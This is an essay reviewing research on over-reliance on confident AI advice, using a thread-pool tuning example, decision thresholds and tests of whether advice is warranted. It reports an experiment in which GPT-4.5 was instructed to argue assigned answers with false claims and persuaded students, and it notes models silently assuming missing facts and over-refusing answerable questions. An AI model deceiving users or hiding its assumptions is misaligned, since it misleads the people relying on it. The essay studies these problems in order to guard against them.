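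A standing disclaimer has a similar weakness because it appears on good and bad advice alike. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each led people to accept fewer wrong answers in some settings, but generally did not make them better at choosing which answers to accept. Some participants became more confident after a poor choice. In the Meta incident, the employee also followed the advice despite a disclaimer.

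### Whether people learn from an assistant's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people may stop believing a confident assistant after it has misled them a few times, depending on whether they learn that it was wrong.

In the first three experiments, 671 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Most then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, GPT-4.5 argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's original answer.

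The table shows how often it persuaded students on that last question.

| Last question | Feedback on earlier questions | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student was sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. (The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.) With feedback, students trusted the bad assistant much less, although it still persuaded 61% of those who were unsure.

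Feedback could also make students too trusting. In the third row, the assistant had been right four times before it argued for a wrong answer, and it persuaded 67% of the students to give up a correct answer they had been sure of. Similarly, an assistant that has given an engineer several good answers about PostgreSQL may still be wrong about a server whose workload it doesn't know.

Discussion made wrong answers more persuasive. In the experiment where students were sure of the correct answer, the assistant persuaded 42% of those who talked with it, but only 17% of those who saw a single message that presented the wrong answer as correct and gave no reasons. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

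These percentages probably overstate how often an ordinary assistant would mislead an engineer, since its developers have not told it to win an argument by any means. The students also had nothing to gain or lose from the answers. Still, Jones and colleagues found the effect of feedback both when they compared separate experiments and when they randomly assigned feedback within one experiment.

### Why checking is hard

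People often ask for advice because they don't know the subject well. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers described using AI to get started with unfamiliar tools and languages. One had little experience with authentication (checking who a user is) and got "good directions" from Gemini on designing a solution. The advice may well have been good, but a developer new to authentication would have had trouble recognizing bad advice.

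Jones and colleagues found some evidence that knowledge helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the first question they discussed, which they felt sure about, students accepted the assistant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, they accepted right and wrong answers at about the same rate. But feeling knowledgeable may not be enough, since participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study who rated their own expertise highly were not clearly better at judging the models' answers.

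Even people with relevant skills can accept a wrong answer because it looks plausible. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested programmers on postconditions, which are statements of what must be true after code runs. For a function that sorts a list, one postcondition is that no item is larger than the next. The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident either way. For one function, 92% judged the correct postcondition accurately, but only 10% judged the incorrect one accurately.

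If these programmers reviewed 100 postconditions, half of them wrong, they would accept about 37 correct ones and 26 incorrect ones. Only 59% of the postconditions they accepted would be right, a small improvement on the original 50%. The programmers at least had the code in front of them, but someone advised to add threads cannot find server B's lock by rereading the advice.

People can also accept familiar suggestions without checking them carefully. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered ChatGPT's replies to include insecure code. Developers often trusted suggestions such as MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break, and did not check the output properly. Security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of insecure code.

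People can also overlook a missing fact because of how they check advice. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who reviewed data analyses produced by AI. They first looked at what the tool had done, and only examined whether the result made sense if something seemed wrong. An engineer who checks advice this way might confirm that a setting exists and the explanation is sound without asking whether the setting suits the server. The paper also cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking takes more effort, and testing a change under a realistic load usually takes far more effort than reading an explanation.

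Learning from results can also be difficult. The students in the feedback groups learned the correct answer immediately, but Jones and colleagues point out that real feedback may be late, unclear or absent. A database setting that works well in a quiet month may fail during the next big sale. If the failure follows both a software release and the setting change, the engineer may blame the wrong one.

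### What developers report about trust and checking

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), published in November, surveyed about 116 people about AI-assisted software development. Only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, although most had reason to be careful:

| Experience with AI-generated code or answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Accepted code that later revealed a subtle bug, at least once | 99.1% |
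| Accepted such code more than once or twice | 78.5% |
| Received an answer that was confident but outdated | 75.9% |
| Received code that was valid but logically wrong | 70.7% |

Respondents with more years of experience tended to read more carefully and were less likely to accept code because the AI sounded confident. Those who planned their prompts or broke tasks into smaller parts were also less swayed by the AI's confidence. These correlations were modest (0.26 to 0.40 in size) and don't show that planning prompts makes people more careful. The survey is also small and self-reported. Someone who skips some lines may still test the code thoroughly, so the 25.0% figure does not mean the other 75% ran code without checking it.

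Other studies describe more cautious habits. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), developers often followed a "trust but verify" pattern, treating AI suggestions as drafts and looking for outside evidence before believing them. *ARGUS* (2026) evaluated an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The on-call engineers verified each suggested command before running it. But there were only six engineers, all from one team, assessing a tool their own organization had built.

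Security staff worry that such checks may weaken over time. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centers, where analysts decide which alerts are real attacks. Their usual problem is false alarms, but as they hand more work to language models, they worry more that over-reliance will make them miss attacks. If the assistant wrongly dismisses an attack, they may not find out until the damage appears.

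The habits people describe probably depend on the task. An engineer can inspect a command before running it, but checking whether 128 threads is the right number requires a measurement. The surveys and interviews mostly cover code and fault diagnosis, so they provide little evidence of how often people test advice on settings.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance can be just as harmful, although researchers have studied it less. In the two-server example, server B's owner loses by following the advice to add threads, but server A's owner would miss a fourfold gain in throughput by rejecting it.

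Participants in the experiments also made this opposite error. The programmers who missed half of the incorrect postconditions also failed to recognize 26.1% of the correct ones. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer to 82% of the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models were weak on these questions, but participants did slightly worse by overruling them because they had no better information.

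Hedging every answer would not solve either problem. Let w be the share of an assistant's answers that are wrong, and let a and b be the shares of its wrong and right answers that carry a hedge. Then

chance that a hedged answer is wrong = w × a / (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

Suppose 30% of the answers are wrong, and the assistant hedges 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Then 77% of hedged answers are wrong (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07)), compared with only 9% of unhedged ones, so the engineer can use the hedges to decide which advice to check first. If the assistant hedges everything, only 30% of hedged answers are wrong, and the hedges no longer help the engineer choose. An engineer who sees "this may not apply to your system" under every reply will probably learn to skip it.

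## How much to rely on the advice, and on what evidence

An engineer who receives a confident recommendation can act on it, check it first or ignore it. A short argument explains why the assistant's confidence should not settle that choice:

1. The best action for a system depends on decisive facts about it.
2. An assistant that works from a summary may lack some of those facts.
3. The assistant's confidence does not reliably fall when it lacks them.
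4. Confidence alone therefore does not justify reliance, which means acting on the advice without checking it independently.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has exceptions. Lesoil and colleagues found that configurations of the compression tool xz rank much the same from input to input, so a summary of an xz job is unlikely to omit a decisive fact.

General advice can also beat the default where the best choice varies. The x264 commands that models wrote for Spieker and colleagues did so, and giving PostgreSQL's `shared_buffers` a quarter of the memory seems to bring most servers close to their best performance. Such results are a good reason to follow some general advice, but the assistant's confidence is no further reason. The quarter-of-memory rule deserves trust because it has worked well on many servers, and it would deserve just as much if the assistant had stated it hesitantly.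 Good average results can also hide losses, as when the official guidelines slowed 7 of 22 queries for Lin and colleagues.

The second premise holds whenever the summary is not sufficient. It is weaker if the agent can inspect the system, although the agent may measure the wrong thing.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because confidence carries some information. On short factual questions, right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones noticeably more often than chance would predict. But confidence seems least reliable when a fact is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of declining when the context is insufficient. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time without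 saying so. An assistant might still prove well calibrated on one team's requests, but then the team's records would justify relying on it.

The conclusion also requires a standard for how likely advice must be to work to be worth acting on. Checking takes time, so an engineer who checks everything could lose more time than bad advice would waste. Both the standard and whether checking is worthwhile can be calculated.

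### Working out the decision for the two servers

Suppose the owner of a server with a full thread pool and an idle processor is considering 128 threads. The change gains 100 if the server is like A, where the threads wait on a remote service, and loses 300 if it is like B, where they queue for a lock. The unit could be thousands of dollars. If p is the chance that the server is like A, then

expected value of raising the count = 100p − 300(1 − p) = 400p − 300

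which is positive only if p is above 75%. The summary warrants 70%, which gives −20, so the owner would do better to leave the setting alone. At the 95% that an overconfident assistant claims, the same change appears to be worth +80.

The owner could also trace the waiting threads first, at a loss of 5, and raise the thread count only if the server is like A. Or the owner could try 128 threads with a quick way to return to 32, which might limit the loss to 20.

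| Action | Server is like A (70%) | Server is like B (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the count at 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise it to 128 at once | +100 | −300 | −20 |
| Trace the waits first | +95 | −5 | 65 |
| Run a quickly reversible trial | +100 | −20 | 64 |

The last two options are far better than the first two. Even if the true figure were 95%, they would still be better than raising the count immediately, which would be worth 80, compared with 90 for tracing first and 94 for the trial.

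Tracing first and running the trial also depend less on knowing p. If the owner knows only that p is between 60% and 80%, raising the count at once is worth between −60 and +20, so the owner cannot tell whether it is a good idea. Tracing first is worth between 55 and 75, and the trial between 52 and 76.

A trace can be misleading. If it missed the lock on one in ten servers like B, tracing first would be worth 56 instead of 65. A trace might also fail to show that a remote service has no spare capacity, which a trial under a realistic load would reveal.

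### When to check and when to act

Let G be the gain if the advice is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a measurement that settles the matter. Then

acting at once beats doing nothing if p > L / (G + L)

measuring first beats acting at once if c < (1 − p) × L

The first condition has the same form as the threshold for answering under a scoring rule that penalizes mistakes. The second addresses the objection that checking takes time, and the same calculation shows when a clarifying question is worth asking. Here the expected loss from acting at once is 0.3 × 300 = 90, far more than the loss of 5 from running a trace, so the trace is well worth running.

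Being able to undo a change reduces the loss, L. Cutting L from 300 to 20 lowers the threshold for acting from 75% to about 17%. But this works only if the harm shows up quickly and undoing the change also undoes the harm. A trial at three in the morning may never fill the pool, so server B could pass it and then slow down at noon. Some changes, such as deleting data, can't be undone quickly.

An engineer can follow plausible advice when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to undo. When a mistake could do serious harm, the engineer should measure first, provided that the expected loss outweighs the effort of measuring. If neither a measurement nor a safe trial is possible, acting makes sense only with good evidence that p, the probability that the advice is correct, is above the threshold for acting.

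### Where the probability should come from

The table lists kinds of evidence about how likely the advice is to be right, from strongest to weakest. The order is based on judgment, not measurement.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A record on similar decisions with known outcomes | An estimate of p | Small samples, and cases that differ from the new one |
| Advice that changes with a decisive fact and holds when an irrelevant one changes | The assistant uses the facts it receives | It may still lack the fact |
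| A named observation that would reverse the advice | A fact worth checking | The assistant may be wrong about what drives its advice |
| A current source | The general facts are up to date | The source describes the product, not this server |
| The same answer on repeated attempts | The answer is not random | A missing fact can produce the same mistake every time |

The assistant's track record comes first among the evidence because it measures how often the assistant's advice is right. Suppose an assistant has given advice on 20 similar thread pools and 18 of its recommendations were right. The 95% confidence interval for that 90% rate runs from about 70% to 97%, so the true rate could be below the 75% threshold. With 36 right out of 40, the interval would run from about 77% to 96%, which is entirely above the threshold.

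Earlier requests count as similar only if both the decision and the summary given to the assistant resemble those in the new request. If the 20 earlier requests all included a trace of the waiting threads, the record is of little use for a request without one. The team also has to include advice that turned out badly or that nobody followed, and to treat the record with caution after the provider updates the model. Few teams have such records, because finding out whether a recommendation was right means trying the alternatives.

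### The changed-fact test

An engineer without a record can still test how the assistant handles the facts. The method is to send the same request several times with one detail changed, using a new conversation each time. For the two servers, it might look like this:

| Detail added to the request | Sound advice |
|---|---|
| None | More threads only if the waits are of the right kind, or a question about them |
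| The threads are waiting for a payment provider with spare capacity | Raise the count |
| The threads are waiting for one shared lock | Do not raise the count; shorten the time each request holds the lock |
| The server has a new name | The same as with no added detail |

An assistant that recommends 128 threads in every case is ignoring the fact that should determine the number, and its advice deserves little weight. If its recommendation changes when the server's name changes, it is responding to something irrelevant.

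An assistant may handle both kinds of wait correctly but still recommend 128 threads when the request mentions neither. It understands locks, but its answer to the original request rests on an unstated guess that the server is like A, so passing the test does not raise p above 70%. From the test, the owner learns which fact to find and that the assistant will probably use it well.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, developed a broader version of this test for decisions with no answer key. They gave seven models 100 choices between two options, drawn from everyday and professional life. Each recommendation went through four stages:

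1. The researchers repeated the question ten times.
2. They reworded it without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options.
3. They narrowed the context in eight ways, as in asking about human resources managers instead of managers.
4. They broadened or shifted the context in eight ways.

A recommendation had "No Warrant" if the assistant reversed it even once in the first two stages. It had "Conditional Warrant" if the assistant reversed it only when the context was narrowed, so the user has to find out which narrower case applies. Unconditional advice to raise the thread count would have "Conditional Warrant" if the assistant reversed it only for narrower cases, such as servers with a contended lock.

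GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest model in the study, received No Warrant for 25 recommendations and Conditional Warrant for 26. The small Llama 3.1 8B received No Warrant for 81. Stated confidence was a poor substitute for the test. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat venue, but both changed their answers after the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

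Vardi and Sedoc could not check whether the recommendations were right. They found that people agreed more with one another on questions where a model's advice had stronger warrant, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for six of the models. But people can agree on a bad choice, and the study did not involve advice about a particular technical system. Testing too few variations also makes advice look better supported than it is. An automatic generator might never produce a variation that mentions a lock, so Vardi and Sedoc suggest letting people with local knowledge propose their own.

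### Irrelevant changes and removed evidence

Models often change their advice slightly when the same evidence is worded differently. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models received the same probabilities stated either as gains or as losses. The wording moved the recommendation into a different category in 32.4% of the groups of matching questions, but rarely reversed it between yes and no. Putting the probabilities into one standard form first reduced the changes to 6.7% in repeated runs. An engineer can do something similar by always giving both figures, such as a 70% chance that a change helps and a 30% chance that it does not.

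Earlier turns in a conversation also affect the answer, so each version of the request needs a new conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier reply from the assistant made a Gemma model 31.9 percentage points less likely to decline when the evidence was neutral. With an insistent user, gpt-oss declined 41.3 points more often, possibly because the user asked it to confirm a claim that the evidence did not support.

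Removing the relevant evidence is a stricter test than changing it. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex analyze 11 datasets and answer a yes-or-no question about each, on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). In half of the runs, they first shuffled every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They also made changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding unrelated columns, hiding the column names or telling the agent which answer to expect.

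The agent consistently answered yes on five datasets and gave clearly different answers on the shuffled data. On five others, it leaned towards no. The remaining dataset, about California schools, is the worrying one because the agent leaned towards yes, with an average score of 55.8, even though its scores overlapped too much with those it gave to meaningless data.

Someone who ran the analysis only once could have received a yes on any of the 11. Most results settled within five runs, but the three hardest cases needed many more. Asking the agent how its answer would compare with the results of repeated analyses helped little. Its estimates correlated at 0.34 with what happened on the real data and at only 0.18 on the shuffled data, where a warning would have been most useful.

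The server owner could apply this idea by deleting the metrics from the request. If the assistant still recommends 128 threads, the metrics probably had little effect on its advice.

### Asking what would reverse the advice

A quicker check is to ask the assistant what observation would make it recommend the opposite. The answer is useful if it describes something the owner can check for, such as a trace showing that the threads are waiting for a lock, but not if it only describes the failure the owner wants to avoid, such as worse performance.

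Models' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the factor a model said drove its choice with the factor that best explained its pattern of choices. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the factor inferred from behavior changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated factor changed it 36.0% of the time. If an assistant says a particular observation would reverse its advice, it is therefore worth including that observation in a new request to check whether the advice does reverse.

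Even when a model names the right factor, its specific suggestion may not work. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), 13 models explained to people why a known decision rule had denied their requests and proposed changes to reverse the decision. When the researchers ran the rule with exactly those changes, the advice worked in 8% to 56% of the explanations, depending on the model. A more lenient score, which credited any change to the facts the explanation cited, ranged from 37% to 95%. Similarly, an assistant could be right that a server needs more threads but wrong that it needs 128.

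### Sources and repeated answers

A current source can rule out some mistakes. The inaccurate advice at Amazon came from an outdated internal wiki, and a default chosen for spinning disks may not suit a solid-state drive. An engineer can ask which document and version the assistant used, then open it. Checking the source mostly catches errors of general knowledge, not gaps in what the assistant knows about the server.

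Agreement among a model's repeated answers is even weaker evidence. Wu and Xiao found that a model could give the same wrong answer ten times in a row when a definition was missing. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 questions that the supplied evidence could not answer but on which a model's repeated answers mostly agreed. A method that declines to answer when the repeated answers disagree declined only 9% of these questions. The figure is low partly because the researchers picked cases with high agreement, but it shows that such cases are not hard to find.

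Asking a model to reconsider its own choice has a similar weakness, because the model may stick with a choice either because it is good or because it is applying the same assumptions again. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) showed each of six models its own car recommendation beside an alternative from an online discussion, without labelling which was which. The models chose the alternative in both presentation orders only 1.9% to 6.5% of the time. Llama-8B had the lowest rate, but in 25.6% of its trials it chose whichever car came first.

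### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

A published benchmark shows how an assistant performed on someone else's questions, not on the user's own. Many popular benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, including the four that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalize wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The models have no tools or documents, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. The main score is

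score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A model that declines every question scores 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. A separate "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

Scores have risen steeply since the launch in November 2025, when the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and 79% of answers right. Those two figures imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and that it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. So when Fable 5.2 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The tiny LFM3-1.7B comes third at 8%, presumably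 because it declines most of the many questions it can't answer correctly.

The best model also depends on how much harm a mistake does. The score weights right and wrong answers equally, but in the thread-count decision a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. Suppose a second model gets 65% right and 2% wrong. It scores 65 − 2 = 63, slightly below Fable 5.2's 79 − 12 = 67. If wrong answers count triple, the second model scores 65 − 6 = 59 and Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 36 = 43.

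A model's general score is a poor guide even to how it will do in a particular subject. In the launch results, models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, and some models with high scores for overall intelligence did badly because they guessed so often. A private server differs from the benchmark more than the subjects differ from each other. One of the benchmark's software questions is which error JavaScript raises when a program tries to delete `super.prop`, and the answer is the same on every machine. A model that can detect gaps in its recall of such facts can still fail to detect that a request leaves out a lock. The benchmark's instructions also allow "I don't know" as an answer, but users seldom tell the assistant that this is acceptable.

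A good score in software engineering is therefore a reason to prefer one assistant over another for questions about how software works, but it is not an estimate of p for a decision about a particular server.

### What a useful reply contains

Three things make a recommendation from a thin summary safer to use: the condition under which it holds, the assumption behind any preference, and the cheapest check that would settle the matter. Suppose server B's owner sends the same metrics as before, including a processor that is 10% busy, and asks whether to raise the count to 128. A poor reply would be:

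> Yes. Your processor is 90% idle, so the thread pool is limiting throughput. Setting it to 128 should roughly quadruple throughput. I'm 95% confident.

A better one would be:

> Whether to raise the thread count depends on what the busy threads are waiting for, which these figures don't show. I'd raise it if they're waiting for a remote service with spare capacity, but if they're waiting for a shared lock, more threads will only make each request slower. I lean towards the remote service because that is common in web applications, but I'm assuming you have no heavily used lock. You could check by taking a few thread dumps while the pool is full and seeing where most of the threads have stopped.

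The second reply is longer, but the owner can act on it within minutes.

Hallak and colleagues' framework for spotting hidden assumptions distinguishes among facts the user states, inferences the model makes, assumptions it adds, firm requirements and preferences. If a car buyer mentions harsh winters, the model has reason to ask about driving in snow, but not to treat all-wheel drive as a requirement. Similarly, "10% busy" is a fact from the server's owner, while "the thread pool is holding you back" is an assumption that the assistant presents as a finding in the poor reply.

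### Systems built to decline

Developers can also build a system to decline to answer when it lacks grounds, so that users don't have to run these tests themselves. Two papers from August 2026 take different approaches to this.

Nguyen and colleagues check whether a model's answer comes from the evidence it received. Their method replaces the names in the question and the evidence with invented ones, asks again, and translates the new answer back. It does this three times and declines to answer unless at least two of the new answers match the original. In one example, the question was which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage included only the fact that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" all five times. When an invented name replaced Bale's, it replied in two of three attempts that the text lacked the information.

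On the 200 difficult questions, this method declined 71%, compared with 9% for the method based on repeated agreement. On a separate test in which no question had a supported answer, GPT-5.1 declined 5.1% of the time by default and 70.1% with the method. On two tests made up mainly of answerable questions, the method declined under 1%, so it withheld few useful answers there.

The method suits questions about named people, places and organizations, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude procedural reasoning from its scope. It would probably not help server B's owner, because renaming the server doesn't change the full thread pool or the idle processor. The assistant could therefore recommend 128 threads every time and still pass.

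A system that recognizes obvious gaps in the evidence can still miss subtler ones. In *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), a language model had to decline to answer when a medical note lacked the necessary evidence. It declined every time when the researchers removed the evidence entirely. When they hid only the key clue about timing, it declined 66.9% of the time, and 48.3% of the answers it did give were right. A smaller model trained to detect missing evidence declined to answer for 98.0% of those notes.

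Declining also has drawbacks. *Know2Guess* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B struck a better balance, declining 94% of the first group and 4% of the second. If the assistant declines and the engineer then guesses, the outcome may be no better than if the assistant had guessed.

*Never the Number* (Zhelun Wu, 2026) describes a design, called structural abstention, that involves no confidence estimates. A language model can help work out what the user is asking but never produces the answer. Ordinary code matches the request against a fixed list of question types. The system restates the question in plain language, and the code queries the database only after the user confirms the restatement. If nothing on the list matches, the system cannot answer, so it suggests the nearest questions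 it can answer.

While at Apple, Wu led development of such a system for sales staff. It ran for about two years with a few thousand question templates. One user asked for sales at "premium-tier and standard authorized stores" in a city. Some stores belonged to both groups, so adding the two totals would have counted them twice. A model that writes its own database queries might have returned a plausible wrong number, but this system prompted the user to choose one group at a time.

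Wu gives three conditions for using the design: users take the output as fact without inspecting the query, their questions follow a limited number of patterns, and a wrong answer is worse than a refusal. None of these conditions holds for an analyst who reads database queries fluently and is investigating an anomaly in familiar data. Such an analyst would find that the system gets in the way.

There is little evidence for the design. Wu publishes no accuracy figures, the team never counted how often the system declined to answer, and nobody has tested the central claim that users notice its failures more often than those of a system that generates answers freely. A mistake in a template would also go unnoticed. The company eventually moved to a more flexible system in which a language model uses tools to write the queries, though the database still does the arithmetic. Results from other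 deployed systems are scarce too. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes one that withholds any answer below a fixed threshold, but gives no figures for this feature because the evaluation data excluded every case without a determinable answer.

The same idea could work for tuning advice. A tool for thread pools could refuse to recommend a pool size until somebody fills in a field for what the busy threads are waiting for. That would protect server B's owner, because engineers already know that locks matter. It would not help with a standby database that also serves product searches, unless somebody had thought to add a field for that.
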